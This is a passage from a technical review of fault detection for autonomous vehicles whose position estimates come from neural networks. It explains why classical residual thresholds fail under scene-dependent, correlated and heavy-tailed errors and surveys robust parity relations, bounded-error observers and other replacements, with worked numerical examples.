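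Kong and colleagues also tested what happens when the true fault is not on the list. Their software first rejects every hypothesis whose innovations do not fit a chi-square distribution. In a simulation of two water tanks, a fifth of the trials had an unlisted fault. When they removed the rejection step and the related rule for resetting the probabilities, the failure rate approached 20 per cent, because the software attributed each unlisted fault to a listed one. Such a safeguard is important for a perception monitor because nobody can list every scene that confuses a neural network.

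### A spacecraft that turns its camera

Han and colleagues applied active diagnosis to perception. They calculated several "reliability tests" from intermediate results rather than testing only the final position estimate. These tests used measures such as the number of recognisable surface points in an image, the sharpness of the image and how far the points had moved since the last frame. They give more information about the cause of an error, but they require access to the inside of the perception software, which calculating a residual does not.

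For every fault on a list, the method predicts how the test results should be distributed, given the vehicle's state and a proposed control input u. It treats each fault as if an experimenter had introduced it deliberately, which separates the fault's effect from the conditions in which it usually occurs. When new test results r arrive, Bayes' rule updates the weight w of each fault i:

new wᵢ = wᵢ p(r | u, i) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(r | u, j)

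A fault gains weight if it predicted the results better than its competitors did. To choose the next control input, the method calculates how informative each candidate would be:

EI(u | i) = D[p(r | u, i) ‖ p₀(r)] + Σ D[p(r | u, i) ‖ p(r | u, j)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and p₀ is the distribution without a fault. The first term is larger for inputs that make the fault easier to detect. The sum, over all other faults j, is larger for inputs that make the faults easier to tell apart. A search program tries sequences of inputs in a model and picks one with a high score, which is the weighted total minus a penalty for straying too far from the planned trajectory.

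Han and colleagues simulated a spacecraft flying around an asteroid shaped like Apophis and estimating its position and attitude with a single camera. They introduced three faults: a disturbance that made the spacecraft spin about the camera's axis, so that the scene moved too fast; a broken lens that filled parts of the image with random pixels; and extreme lighting that hid the outer regions of the asteroid. Each fault had a characteristic signature across six reliability tests. Fast motion and bad lighting both reduced the number of recognisable points, for example, but the motion measures rose with fast motion and stayed almost normal with bad lighting.

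These signatures changed with the camera's view. The same fault produced different test results from two positions near the asteroid, so a threshold that suited one position could cause false alarms at the other. The active method used these changes by turning the spacecraft about two of the camera's axes while keeping the asteroid in view.

Every method, including a simple set of fixed thresholds, identified severe faults (those that caused large errors in the position and attitude estimate) within 0.4 seconds, so active diagnosis had no advantage for these. Only the active method identified all the mild faults. The passive version missed the mild spinning motion, the performance of the fixed thresholds depended heavily on the view, and random movements worked less well than chosen ones.

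The experiment simulated three faults, each in a severe and a mild version, which is too few cases to give an error rate. The method assumes that only one fault is present at a time. Its weights always add up to one across the listed faults, so once it has detected a problem, it will give one of them the most weight even if the true cause isn't on the list. The predicted distributions came from 30 simulated examples per fault, using the same kind of simulation as the test cases. For a real spacecraft, they would have to come from experiments.

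The camera software also used geometry rather than a neural network. It located known surface points in the image and calculated the spacecraft's position from them, so it was fairly easy to predict how a turn would affect the tests. It is much harder to predict how a network will respond to low sun from a slightly different angle.

### May a car do the same?

A spacecraft near an asteroid has more room for diagnostic manoeuvres than a car in traffic. Kong and colleagues mention lightly tapping the brakes as a diagnostic input for a car, but even this carries some risk when another vehicle is close behind. A penalty for leaving the planned path would also be too weak for a road. The software would need to keep the car within fixed limits on its distance from other vehicles and from the lane edges, even while the car's own position was in doubt. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre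 lane, has 85 centimetres on each side. If the estimate of its offset from the centre may be wrong by half a metre, there may be only 35 centimetres on one side.

Small movements can still reveal a delay in the images. Suppose the car weaves by 20 centimetres to each side once every four seconds, at 25 metres per second. Its yaw rate then reaches about 0.02 radians per second, and images that arrive 0.2 seconds late produce a heading residual of up to 0.004 radians. This is four times the scatter assumed above, so a few seconds of weaving should be enough to detect the delay. However, passengers and other drivers would notice the weaving and might think the driver was drunk.

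Ordinary driving provides many of the same opportunities to identify the faulty component as a deliberate manoeuvre, without the extra risk. The car slows in traffic, turns on bends and stops at red lights, where the gyroscope should read zero, so any steady reading is a bias. A monitor can consider several explanations until one of these events distinguishes between them. Waiting is usually better than a deliberate manoeuvre if the fault is small and the car can tolerate it in the meantime.

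No manoeuvre can reveal a constant bias in the lane offset, so for that fault the car still needs a separate position source.

### When the cause remains unknown

Antonante and colleagues leave the fault response to the system's designers because it depends on the fault and the vehicle. If the cause is unclear, the car can sometimes choose an action that is safe under every remaining explanation. Suppose the camera and the satellite map give offsets that differ by 60 centimetres, and one is right. Steering for the midpoint puts the car at most 30 centimetres from where it should be, which leaves 55 centimetres to the edge of the lane. This gives the car more time before the faulty source is identified, but it fails if both sources are wrong.

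The car can respond to a larger disagreement by stopping, but it still has to steer while it brakes. Suppose it ignores the camera and holds its course on a straight road using only a gyroscope that reads 0.005 radians per second too high. Braking from 25 metres per second at a gentle 3 metres per second squared takes 8.3 seconds, during which the car drifts 1.4 metres sideways and leaves its lane. At 6 metres per second squared, it drifts only 36 centimetres but is more likely to be hit from behind. Any error in the initial heading adds to the drift.

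A crash at the Indianapolis Motor Speedway shows the danger of a fixed emergency response. According to *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (2025), the software that passes messages between the car's programs froze intermittently and delayed a signal that the vehicle's controller expected. The car went into emergency mode just as it was coming out of a turn. That mode applied the brakes and locked the steering at the last command, and the car crashed.

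In *Enhancing State Estimator for Autonomous Racing* (2023), another racing team's car switched to following the track wall, which it perceived directly, whenever its position estimate failed. When all its satellite receivers degraded severely, the normal steering command would have driven the car into the wall, but the fallback kept it away until the position estimate recovered. The fallback also kept the car at a safe distance from the wall when the team accidentally loaded a wrong path. The software did not have to find the cause in either case, because following the wall required neither the position estimate nor the path. A road car needs a fallback that is similarly independent of the components that may be at fault, which rules out following lane markings with the lane network when that network is one of them.

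## Which assumptions behind the threshold fail for neural network outputs?

A threshold has a predictable false-alarm rate only if the vehicle model is correct and the noise meets the assumptions used to set the threshold. The vehicle model already fails in hard bends and on snow. When the measurement comes from a neural network, every assumption about the noise can fail too, largely because the network's error depends on the scene, which changes much more slowly than the camera takes pictures.

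In the lane example, the network's estimate d̂ = h(z(x, e)) depends on the car's state x and on unmeasured surroundings e, such as light, weather and road markings. It helps to split the estimate into parts:

d̂(k) = d(k) + b(x, e) + s(x, e) n(k)

Here b is the average error in scenes of this kind, s is the scatter around that average, and n is random noise with zero mean and a standard deviation of 1. Setting a classical threshold means assuming that b is zero and s is a known constant, which is nearly true for a gyroscope on a test bench.

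### An error that depends on the scene

Niknejad, Sankar and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers*, describe a camera-based neural network in a similar way to control a small wheeled robot. They reject the usual assumption that perception errors are Gaussian and identically distributed, because a network is more accurate near the states covered by its training data. They assume a limit on the error only within a certain distance of the robot's normal operating point. Their formula makes the image depend only on the robot's state, so it leaves out light and weather, which matter more on a road than in a laboratory.

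Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) measured this dependence for other road users in *PEM*. They replayed the 1,000 scenes of the nuScenes dataset through Apollo's perception software and compared its output with the human labels. No single error distribution was adequate for their purpose, so they divided the car's surroundings into sectors 30 degrees wide and 10 metres deep, with four levels of visibility, and fitted a separate average error, scatter and detection rate to each combination. Detection generally became less likely as more of an object was hidden. They warn that pooling statistics over hidden and visible objects can give a biased picture.

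A threshold based on errors pooled across conditions can be too loose in one condition and cause too many false alarms to be useful in another. Suppose a car spends 80 per cent of its time in good light, where the camera's offset estimates have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, and 20 per cent in low sun, where the standard deviation is 15 centimetres. The pooled standard deviation is 8.1 centimetres. A designer who compares the camera with an accurate reference would therefore set a three-sigma threshold of 24 centimetres and expect 194 false alarms an hour at 20 frames per second. The actual rate would be about one every ten hours in good light and about 7,700 an hour in low sun, or one frame in nine.

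### A bias without a fault

The average error b is often not zero even when nothing has gone wrong. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) gives an idea of the sizes involved. It fitted a straight line to the positions of production cars near the middle of bends:

lane deviation in metres = −8.327 κ + 0.214

Curvature κ accounted for about two-thirds of the variation. In a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the first term is a shift of 8 centimetres towards the outside. The second term is an offset of 21 centimetres regardless of the bend. These figures describe where the cars drove, so the steering controller and the measuring equipment may have contributed to them as well as the lane network.

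If a network had a constant bias of 21 centimetres, the cumulative sum test for a 10-centimetre bias would raise an alarm 0.6 seconds after the monitor started, and again 0.6 seconds after every reset. Subtracting the average bias would correct only the constant part. The part that depends on curvature appears in each bend and disappears after it, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same in rain.

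### The network's own statement of its uncertainty

If the scatter s changes from scene to scene, the network might report it. Engineers train a network to do this by giving it a second output, σ, and minimising

error² / (2σ²) + ln σ

A large σ shrinks the first term but increases the second, so the best value of σ is the typical size of the error in images like the current one. A Kalman filter can then use σ² in place of the fixed measurement covariance R. In *A Hybrid Neural-Assisted Unscented Kalman Filter for Unmanned Ground Vehicle Navigation* (2026), for example, a network predicts the standard deviations of the north, east and down position measurements, and the filter builds a new R from them at every step.

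In the most relevant test, from *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find the four corners of a runway in an image and estimate its uncertainty about each. The corners give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and attitude have only six unknowns, so two independent checks remain, as in a parity relation. The software calculates the best-fitting position and where the corners should appear from there. It then sums the squared differences between these and the detected corners, each divided by its estimated variance. If the estimated uncertainties are right and the errors are Gaussian, the sum follows a chi-square distribution.

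On 1,261 validation images it followed that distribution closely, which is good evidence that classical thresholds can sometimes work with neural networks. The check also clearly separated these results from cases in which the team had shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres, a mistake the network made on a real example.

The stated uncertainties were still somewhat too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. In the lane example, scatter 20 per cent above the stated value would raise the false alarm rate from one in 1,000 hours to about 160 in 1,000 hours. They also warn that the network may give badly wrong estimates with high confidence on images unlike its training data. On such images, nothing in the training ensures that σ, which comes from the same network, grows when the position estimate goes wrong.

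Runways are also an easy case. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) added uncertainty estimates to a network that locates points in images, and found that a Gaussian model was substantially better calibrated on runways than on more varied images. It attributes this to the limited range of views and to other objects seldom hiding a runway's corners. City streets are seen from a wider range of views, and other objects block the view more often.

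The covariance between measurements is harder to get right than their individual variances. In *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024) fed position estimates with their own covariances into a Kalman filter, using real sensor data from one runway approach. Filtering halved the uncertainty in each direction, and each direction remained well calibrated on its own, but the three together did not. This matters for an alarm because the normalised innovation squared, ε, uses the whole covariance matrix. In simulations, the team also gave the errors at different corners a correlation of 0.7, because they had seen such correlations in real measurements. Estimators that ignored the correlation became overconfident.

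A filter can track well even when its innovations break the assumptions of the test. In *Learned Uncertainty Calibration for Visual Inertial Localization* (2021), a filter that combined a camera with inertial sensors had small position errors on an indoor test recording. But its innovations were clearly not white noise, and the distribution of their normalised squares barely overlapped the chi-square distribution, so a threshold from a chi-square table would have been meaningless.

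### Errors that persist from frame to frame

Two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart show almost the same road in almost the same light, so a network that misjudges the first will probably misjudge the second in the same direction. In the 2024 runway study, Valentin and colleagues avoided strongly correlated errors by using only measurements at least one second apart, by which time the correlation had dropped below a third. If the correlation falls by the same factor in every frame, a value of one third after a second corresponds to about 0.95 between consecutive frames at 20 frames per second. A lane network on a road may differ, but 0.95 is a reasonable value for a worked example.

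Let each error have a standard deviation σ, and let the correlation between frames j steps apart be ρʲ. For a long window of N frames, the variance of the average is approximately

(σ²/N) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.95 the second factor is 39, so the standard deviation is √39 ≈ 6.2 times the value for independent errors. A minute of video contains 1,200 frames but only about as much information as 31 independent measurements. An alarm set at three standard deviations, assuming independent errors, is actually at 3/6.2 = 0.48 of the true standard deviation. It sounds in about 63 per cent of healthy windows instead of 0.27 per cent.

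For the three-frame parity residual, with its weights of 1, −2 and 1, the effect is the reverse. Its variance is

σ² (6 − 8ρ + 2ρ²)

Independent errors give a variance of 6σ², or a standard deviation of 2.45σ. With ρ = 0.95, the variance is 0.205σ² and the standard deviation 0.45σ, because an error that hardly changes between frames mostly cancels in the differences. A threshold that assumes independent errors is therefore about 5.4 times too loose.

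| Test, with errors of 5 cm | Standard deviation if errors were independent | With correlation 0.95 | Result of a nominal three-sigma threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over one minute | 0.14 cm | 0.89 cm | Alarm in 63% of healthy windows |
| Three-frame parity residual | 12.2 cm | 2.3 cm | Threshold of 37 cm where 7 cm would do |

The test would normally miss a sudden jump of 30 centimetres, even though that is 13 times the true scatter of the parity residual. The same broken assumption causes false alarms in a test that adds measurements and missed faults in a test that subtracts them. No single safety factor on σ can correct both, because the first test needs a higher threshold and the second a lower one.

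Correlated errors affect the cumulative sum test as they affect averages. In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the sum reaches its threshold if the residual averages about 14.4 centimetres for one second. If the errors are independent, this is 6.4 standard deviations of the one-second average and practically never happens. With a correlation of 0.95, it is only 1.7 standard deviations, and an average this large occurs in a given direction in about one second out of twenty. A test designed for one false alarm in 1,000 hours would then produce a few every minute.

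Missed detections also persist from one frame to the next, so Piazzoni and colleagues describe detection by a Markov chain, in which the chance of missing an object depends on whether the software missed it in the previous frame. Suppose a detector misses an object in 5 per cent of frames. If the misses were independent, a miss would have about a 2 in a trillion chance of continuing for nine more frames. If a missed object instead has a 90 per cent chance of being missed again in the next frame, the chance of nine more misses is 39 per cent.

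People who simulate sensors stopped assuming independent noise long ago. The review *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes models that predict the error at each moment from the previous error and the state of the observed object.

### Heavy tails

The central limit theorem supports assuming Gaussian errors as long as no single influence dominates. Under the theorem, the sum of many independent influences tends towards a Gaussian distribution, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that perception errors often result from many influences together. Valentin and colleagues use the same argument for their runway corners. The argument fails when the network follows a strip of repair tar, because one cause then accounts for nearly the whole error.

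Mixing scenes also produces heavy tails, even if the errors within each scene are Gaussian. In their 2024 simulations, Valentin and colleagues drew three-quarters of the errors from a narrow Gaussian distribution and a quarter from one three times as wide. Their fastest estimator, which assumes Gaussian noise, then failed the calibration test. The table shows how the same mixture would affect a single-frame alarm at 20 frames per second if the designer knew the overall standard deviation exactly.

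| Threshold (standard deviations) | False alarms per hour, Gaussian | False alarms per hour, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 194 | 1,500 |
| 5.7 | 0.001 | 19 |

The Gaussian calculation is wrong by a factor of eight at three standard deviations and by a factor of almost 20,000 at the threshold a manufacturer would need.

There are few measurements of how often real networks make very large errors. *EMPERROR* (2024) trained a generative model to imitate the errors of DETR3D, which detects objects in camera images. The model reproduced the position and velocity errors markedly better than a simpler model with Gaussian errors. This suggests that a Gaussian distribution fits these errors poorly, but it doesn't show how often very large ones occur. The close match on the runway images doesn't show this either. An event that never happens in 1,261 images could still have a probability as high as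 1 in 400, while the threshold for one false alarm in 1,000 hours depends on events with a probability of 1 in 72 million.

### Wrong classes and missing objects

The standard fault model adds an error f to a measurement. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) starts from this form, then splits the error into random jumps, measurement noise and a bounded bias, because all three are common in practice and affect the vehicle differently. A threshold derived from a single σ accounts only for the noise.

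A misclassification can't be described as a number added to the correct output, because classes such as "pedestrian" and "cyclist" are not numbers. The wrong class causes later software to apply the wrong rules. It may use the wrong limit on acceleration, or discard an object's history, as happened before the crash in Tempe. A position residual could stay at zero throughout.

Lists of objects pose a similar problem. Piazzoni and colleagues write the perceived world as the true world plus an error, but if there are five cars on the road and the software reports four, it has to match reported cars to real ones before the lists can be subtracted. They allowed matches up to 10 metres apart, so a car reported 9 metres from its true position has a 9-metre position error, while one reported 11 metres away counts as a missed car and a false detection. The rule therefore removes the largest position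 errors from the statistics, which makes the tails of the error distribution look lighter than they are.

Even when the output is a single number, such as the lane offset, the size of the error caused by a misidentification depends on the scene. If the network mistakes a tar strip for the lane line, the error is the distance between the two, which may be 10 centimetres or a metre. The direction of the error and how it grows depend on the path of the strip. A designer therefore can't list fixed signatures for all such errors, as they could for a drifting gyroscope.

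### No healthy drive to calibrate on

These difficulties would be smaller if engineers could measure the network's errors while it is free of faults, as they can with a gyroscope on a test bench. But a network has no equivalent fault-free state, because its errors on worn paint or in low sun are part of how it normally works. Engineers have to decide when such an error counts as a fault, and the threshold depends on that decision.

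Accurate reference data are also hard to obtain on public roads, and a reference often comes from another network. *OpenLKA* (2025), a large dataset on lane keeping in production cars, uses the lane estimates of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, as a stand-in for the true position. Part of its justification is that the rate of change of the estimated lane deviation closely matches the car's measured sideways speed, which is essentially the offset residual of the lane model. Its other evidence is that the estimated lane width stays nearly constant. The estimates may well be good, but neither check can reveal a constant bias. If both lines are placed 20 centimetres too far left, the rate of change and the width are still right.

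The noise level also depends on the road. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* estimated it for one lane network on two tracks that were not used in training, with the same season, country and camera. The estimate was 1.5 per cent on one track and 1.3 per cent on the other. This difference of about 15 per cent is enough to change the false-alarm rate of a high threshold by a factor of more than ten.

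Adding artificial faults to good recordings avoids only part of the problem. The fault-injection toolkit by Possenti and colleagues leaves some frames uncorrupted at the beginning and end of each recording, but a network may still misinterpret them. Possenti and colleagues also state that they have not calibrated the severity levels against real damaged sensors, so detection rates measured with the toolkit are weak evidence of rates on the road.

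### Causes that several measurements share

Analytical redundancy relies on the sources it compares failing for different reasons. Suppose the camera and the lidar are each wrong 1 time in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both are wrong at once 1 time in 100 million. If only 1 in 100 of the camera's errors has a cause that also produces a lidar error, both are wrong about 1 time in a million, which is 100 times as often.

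Possenti and colleagues argue in their November 2026 taxonomy of sensor faults that the assumption that faults are independent holds reasonably well for an isolated environmental condition but can fail for calibration, software and combined faults.

| Category | Example | What happens in a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A lidar's laser diode loses power | Usually only one sensor changes |
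| Environmental | Low sun, fog | Sun blinds the camera and leaves radar ranges intact; fog affects both camera and lidar |
| Calibration | Vibration shifts a sensor on its mount | Every sensor looks healthy, but positions no longer fit together |
| Software | Frozen or late frames | The data are already wrong when the comparison begins |
| Combined | A cracked lens lets in moisture | The result can look like ordinary variation in the scene |

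The software category is limited to the sensor's own electronics and explicitly excludes errors of the neural network that interprets the data. The taxonomy therefore covers many reasons a network may receive a bad image, but not the network's errors on good images.

When the same network supplies both the heading and the road's curvature, the heading residual can miss an error that affects both, as in the example of the motorway exit. If two quantities have errors with the same standard deviation σ and correlation c, their difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − c)). This is 1.41σ for independent errors, 0.77σ at a correlation of 0.7, and zero at a correlation of 1. Two outputs of one network can therefore agree because both are right or because both have the same error. Valentin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their runway check cannot detect a fault when the errors at all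 the corners are perfectly correlated, because some position of the aircraft then fits the erroneous corners exactly. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* found correlated errors in an object's position and speed. They arise because the camera system calculates speed from successive positions.

**Miscalibration.** *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding et al., 2025) lists misalignment on a bumpy road as a fault of both cameras and lidars, so one pothole could disturb both. Calibration may also make the sensors depend on each other. If a workshop aligns the camera to a lidar that points half a degree to the left, the two sensors agree but share the same error. Checking against vehicle dynamics helps here because the offset residual reveals a constant heading bias.

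The toolkit by Possenti and colleagues includes camera images that arrive between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds late. The heading residual can reveal late images because the gyroscope is on time. If an overloaded computer delays the gyroscope data equally, the measurements all describe where the car was a moment ago, so the residuals stay small and no threshold on them can detect the delay. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a car moving sideways at 1 metre per second during a lane change is 20 centimetres from where its software places it. The monitor has to check the time stamps instead, which works only if the sensors attach them rather than the overloaded computer.

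### Do small, slow errors matter?

A control engineer might reply that much of this is harmless, because the errors that residuals miss most easily are small and slow, and a car can tolerate them. If the network always reports the car 15 centimetres too far left, a controller that steers for zero offset will keep the car 15 centimetres right of centre, but no further. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane would still have 70 centimetres of clearance on that side.

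Other work supports this view. *OpenLKA* (2025), an earlier paper on the same dataset, reports that production cars in normal conditions deviated from the lane centre by around 15 centimetres. *LSM* (2024), a safety measure for lane detection, treats a limited sideways error as safe while the car stays in its lane, and counts a larger one only if it lasts for a minimum distance. Piazzoni and colleagues go further and call a perception error critical only if it leads to unsafe behaviour.

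But the reply does not justify the classical threshold. If a lasting error of 15 centimetres is harmless, an alarm about it is a false alarm, and tests that add up residuals raise such alarms. The reply also applies only to slow errors, so it does not justify the three-frame test's failure to detect a jump.

The assumption that an error is tolerable holds when the error has a known limit well inside the available margin and no other software adds it up over time. A constant lane offset on a wide, straight road can meet these conditions. A drift of 20 centimetres per second does not, because after four seconds it has used up nearly all of the 85 centimetres beside a centred car. A heading bias also fails them if the car has to navigate by adding up its own movements. Narrow lanes at roadworks can remove the margin altogether, and errors that are tolerable individually may together use it up.

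The margin between the network's own noise and the level at which the car leaves its lane can also be smaller than it appears. In the lane network experiments, the controller kept the car in its lane at noise levels up to 1.8 per cent on the first track and 2.0 per cent on the second. Above those levels, the car left the lane in the bends. The network's own noise on the first track was already 1.5 per cent.

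A position error is more likely to matter when it concerns another road user. Piazzoni and colleagues put their error models into a driving simulator and had a pedestrian step in front of the car. The camera-only model detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar model, but its position estimates were too inaccurate for the software to recognise the danger. As a result, the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2 per cent of 500 runs with the camera-only model, and never with the lidar model.

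## What can replace the classical threshold for learned estimates?

A designer who cannot assume small, independent Gaussian errors has to assume something else. The available repairs differ mainly in what that is.

| Repair | What the designer no longer needs | What has to be true instead |
|---|---|---|
| Filter tuned to tolerate model mismatch | An exact vehicle model | Future drives have the same kinds of mismatch as the recorded ones |
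| Fixed limit on the perception error | Zero average, independence in time, Gaussian tails | The error never exceeds the limit |
| Threshold taken from ranked past residuals | A known distribution | New residuals arise under the same conditions as the recorded ones |
| Neural network inside the monitor | A complete set of equations | The second network also works outside its training data |

Designers can combine these repairs, for example by tuning a filter on recorded drives and then setting its threshold from ranked residuals.

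### Filters that tolerate a wrong model

Parity weights cancel the unknown state exactly only if the model is correct. If speed or tyre stiffness is uncertain, there may be no set of weights that cancels the state for every possible value. Chow and colleagues therefore look for weights that come as close as possible to cancelling it across all plausible values.

The designer first picks a number of representative models, such as the same car at several speeds. Each has its own observability matrix, and the designer places these matrices side by side:

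[O₁ O₂ … O_L]

A singular value decomposition then finds a set of perpendicular weight vectors, each with a singular value. A singular value of zero means that the weights cancel the state in every model, and a small one means that they nearly do. This gives a list of parity relations ordered from most to least robust. The state variables need scaling first, because otherwise a radian of heading counts as much as a metre of offset. Adding columns that describe the noise makes the same calculation suppress noise too.

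Suppose a car drives on a straight road at an unknown speed between 20 and 30 metres per second, with perception running at 20 frames per second. The heading relation, which compares the change in heading with the gyroscope, does not depend on speed here, so its singular value is zero and it ranks first. The offset relation needs the speed to predict the drift, and the best compromise is close to assuming 25 metres per second. If the true speed is 30 and the heading error is 0.02 radians, the residual is wrong by half a centimetre per frame.

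The example also shows why robustness can't be the only aim. A knock that turns the camera has a lasting effect on the offset relation but not on the heading relation, so a designer who kept only the most robust relation would miss it. Chow and colleagues offer a second criterion for such cases. The designer adds models of the failed machine and looks for weights that keep the residual small for the healthy models and large for the failed ones. The calculation also gives the maximum number of relations useful for detecting that failure. Lou, Willsky and Verghese returned to the subject a year later in *Optimally robust redundancy relations for failure detection in uncertain systems* (1985).

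Shui, Duan and colleagues extended parity relations to general nonlinear systems in *A Nonlinear Analytical Redundancy Method for Sensor Fault Diagnosis* and applied them to an engine's air intake. The relations' coefficients are valid only near one operating point, so engineers have to divide the working range into regimes beforehand. For a camera network, those regimes would have to account for light and road surface as well as speed, and no one has a set of models for low-sun conditions.

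Recorded data can take the place of such a list. In the method that Sheikhi and colleagues describe, engineers record drives without faults and calculate what the linear model would have produced with the same inputs. They pass the difference through the filter, which gives the mismatch part of the residual, r_MM. The filter's coefficients N then solve

minimise ‖r_MM‖² subject to N H = 0 and ‖N F‖∞ ≥ 1

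H describes how the unknown state and disturbances enter the equations, and F describes how the fault enters them. The first condition cancels the state. The second requires at least one coefficient of the fault's effect to have a size of 1 or more. Without the second condition, the best filter would have all-zero coefficients and never respond to anything. A computer can solve the problem as a series of quadratic programs, a standard type of optimisation. With several drives, the designer can minimise either the average or the worst mismatch.

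This suits learned estimates because the recordings can include the network's output. Errors in that output then count as mismatch whatever their distribution, even if they are biased, correlated or heavy-tailed. The evidence so far comes from other faults, such as the steering faults that van der Ploeg and colleagues estimated with a filter of this type.

The sensitivity condition does not guarantee a lasting response to a constant error. The three-frame weights 1, −2 and 1 satisfy it because the largest coefficient has a magnitude of 2, but a constant error cancels out of the residual. The optimisation may even favour such weights, because a network's ordinary errors change slowly and subtracting neighbouring frames effectively removes them, along with any slow fault. A designer who wants a lasting response to a heading bias should therefore also require that the effects of a constant fault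 do not sum to zero.

The recordings also have to represent future drives. Sheikhi and colleagues mention the scenario approach, a theory of decisions based on random samples, as a source of statistical guarantees for new conditions. In the simplest case, the filter is fixed in advance. If engineers record 99 drives and the next one comes from the same population, there is a 1 in 100 chance that its mismatch exceeds all 99. The guarantee is weaker for a filter tuned on those same drives, because tuning reduced the mismatch on those drives specifically. The sample size is the number of drives, not frames, so guaranteeing a small probability requires many recorded drives.

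The filter will also learn to ignore any error that the network made on every recorded drive, as AVMON's learned correction might.

### A limit on the error instead of a distribution

In a second alternative, the designer assumes only that the perception error stays within a known limit, and calculates the worst effect that errors within that limit could have. This requires no probability model, so the errors may all have the same sign, persist for hours or follow any distribution.

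For camera-based control, this approach goes back to Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*. They treat the network as a "virtual sensor" whose error is small near the states in its training data and may grow with distance from them. If x_d is a training state and S limits how fast the error can change, then for any state x within a set radius

error at x ≤ error at x_d + S ‖x − x_d‖

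Suppose the network is wrong by 3 centimetres at a training position, and the error changes by at most 10 centimetres per metre. Then the network can be wrong by at most 8 centimetres half a metre away. Dean and colleagues estimate this maximum rate of change, S, by sampling densely around each training point, taking the steepest change they find and adding a margin. They then design a controller that keeps the vehicle close to the training states so that the limit continues to hold, which a monitor can't do if it has no control over the car.

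The argument requires the error to change gradually, but the most important errors are often abrupt. If moving the car by a centimetre makes the network switch from the lane line to a strip of repair tar, the error may jump by 40 centimetres. The slope is then 40 metres per metre, which makes the limit useless, and a sample that misses the switch will greatly underestimate the slope.

The theory also assumes that the vehicle's state determines the image. Dean and colleagues note that it can be extended to disturbances that change the network's output by a bounded amount, such as pixel noise or small obstructions. The sun's height and direction could in principle be added to the state, but with ten steps per variable, this would raise the number of images needed around one training point from 100, for offset and heading alone, to 10,000. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*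 (2023), later work on the same problem, describes these early guarantees as applying to simple perception noise.

**From a limit to a threshold.** Take the lane observer that tracks only the offset, with a gain of 0.2. Suppose that the network's error never exceeds 10 centimetres and that slip moves the car by at most 1.25 centimetres per frame. If V and W are these two limits and g is the gain, the error of the observer's prediction can never exceed

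V + W/g = 10 + 1.25/0.2 = 16.25 centimetres

once it has settled. The innovation combines this error with that of the new measurement, so it stays below 26.25 centimetres. An alarm set there will never sound falsely while both limits hold.

The drawback is low sensitivity. A jump is certain to set off the alarm only if it exceeds 52.5 centimetres, because the ordinary errors may offset half of it. The drift of 20 centimetres per second produces an innovation of only 5 centimetres at this gain, so it could continue indefinitely without setting off the alarm.

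### A robot under a ceiling camera

Niknejad and colleagues tested the bounded-error approach on a ROSbot XL, a small robot that can drive in any direction. An overhead camera filmed it in a 2-by-2-metre area. Software reduced each image to a white square on a black background, and a neural network trained on 3,000 such images estimated the robot's position from the square. This task was much easier than finding a lane because the software had already removed most of the effects of lighting and background.

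The team described the possible errors with a zonotope, a symmetric, flat-sided shape that a computer can easily stretch, rotate and add to others. Their zonotope was a rectangle extending about 4.9 centimetres either way from its centre in one direction and 6.7 in the other, with the centre shifted slightly to account for bias. At each step, the observer's error set is the previous set, shrunk by the correction, plus the sets for measurement and process noise. The team chose the gain so that the total always fits inside the original set.

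In the experiment, the errors stayed within the calculated set, while a controller designed for Gaussian noise occasionally had larger errors. The bounded-error controller scored 27 per cent lower on a combined measure of tracking error and control effort, where lower is better. This comparison depends on how well the team tuned the Gaussian controller, and Niknejad and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour of such designs is highly sensitive to the chosen weights. The experiment also assumed exact heading measurements and no outside disturbances, and it tested control, not fault detection.

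The proof requires every perception error to lie inside the rectangle, but the rectangle covered only 95 per cent of the recorded errors. About ten of the 200 test images therefore produced errors outside it, and the guarantee does not hold when such an error occurs. If these errors were independent and as common in use as in the test, one would occur every seven seconds on average, given the controller's step of 0.35 seconds.

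In practice, the design can tolerate an excluded perception error of up to about 10 centimetres, because the set for the observer's error extends 10 centimetres in each direction. Because the gain is close to 1, an error of 30 centimetres would immediately move the estimate by nearly 30 centimetres, which is outside the set. The next good measurement would remove about 98 per cent of that shift. If the perception error persisted, as a lane network's errors often do, the estimate would stay outside the set for as long as the error lasted.

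The team's simulation departs much further from the assumption. Its noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavy tails and no upper limit, and its noise set leaves out about 24 per cent of the values. The observer still performed better than a Kalman filter that assumed zero-mean noise. This is evidence that the design handles biased noise well, but the proof does not explain this result.

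At 20 frames per second, the 5 per cent of errors outside the limit amount to one frame per second. A designer could widen the limit to include every error in the recordings, but that makes the threshold less sensitive and still does not rule out a larger error later. The designer could instead define any error outside the limit as a fault. That is consistent, but the designer must then work out how often such faults occur, which again requires a probability.

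### Thresholds without a known distribution

Designers who want a false-alarm probability without assuming a single distribution can use distributionally robust methods, which set the threshold for the worst member of a family of distributions. Sheikhi and colleagues note that researchers have recently used these methods to improve fault-detection filters when the noise comes from an uncertain but structured family.

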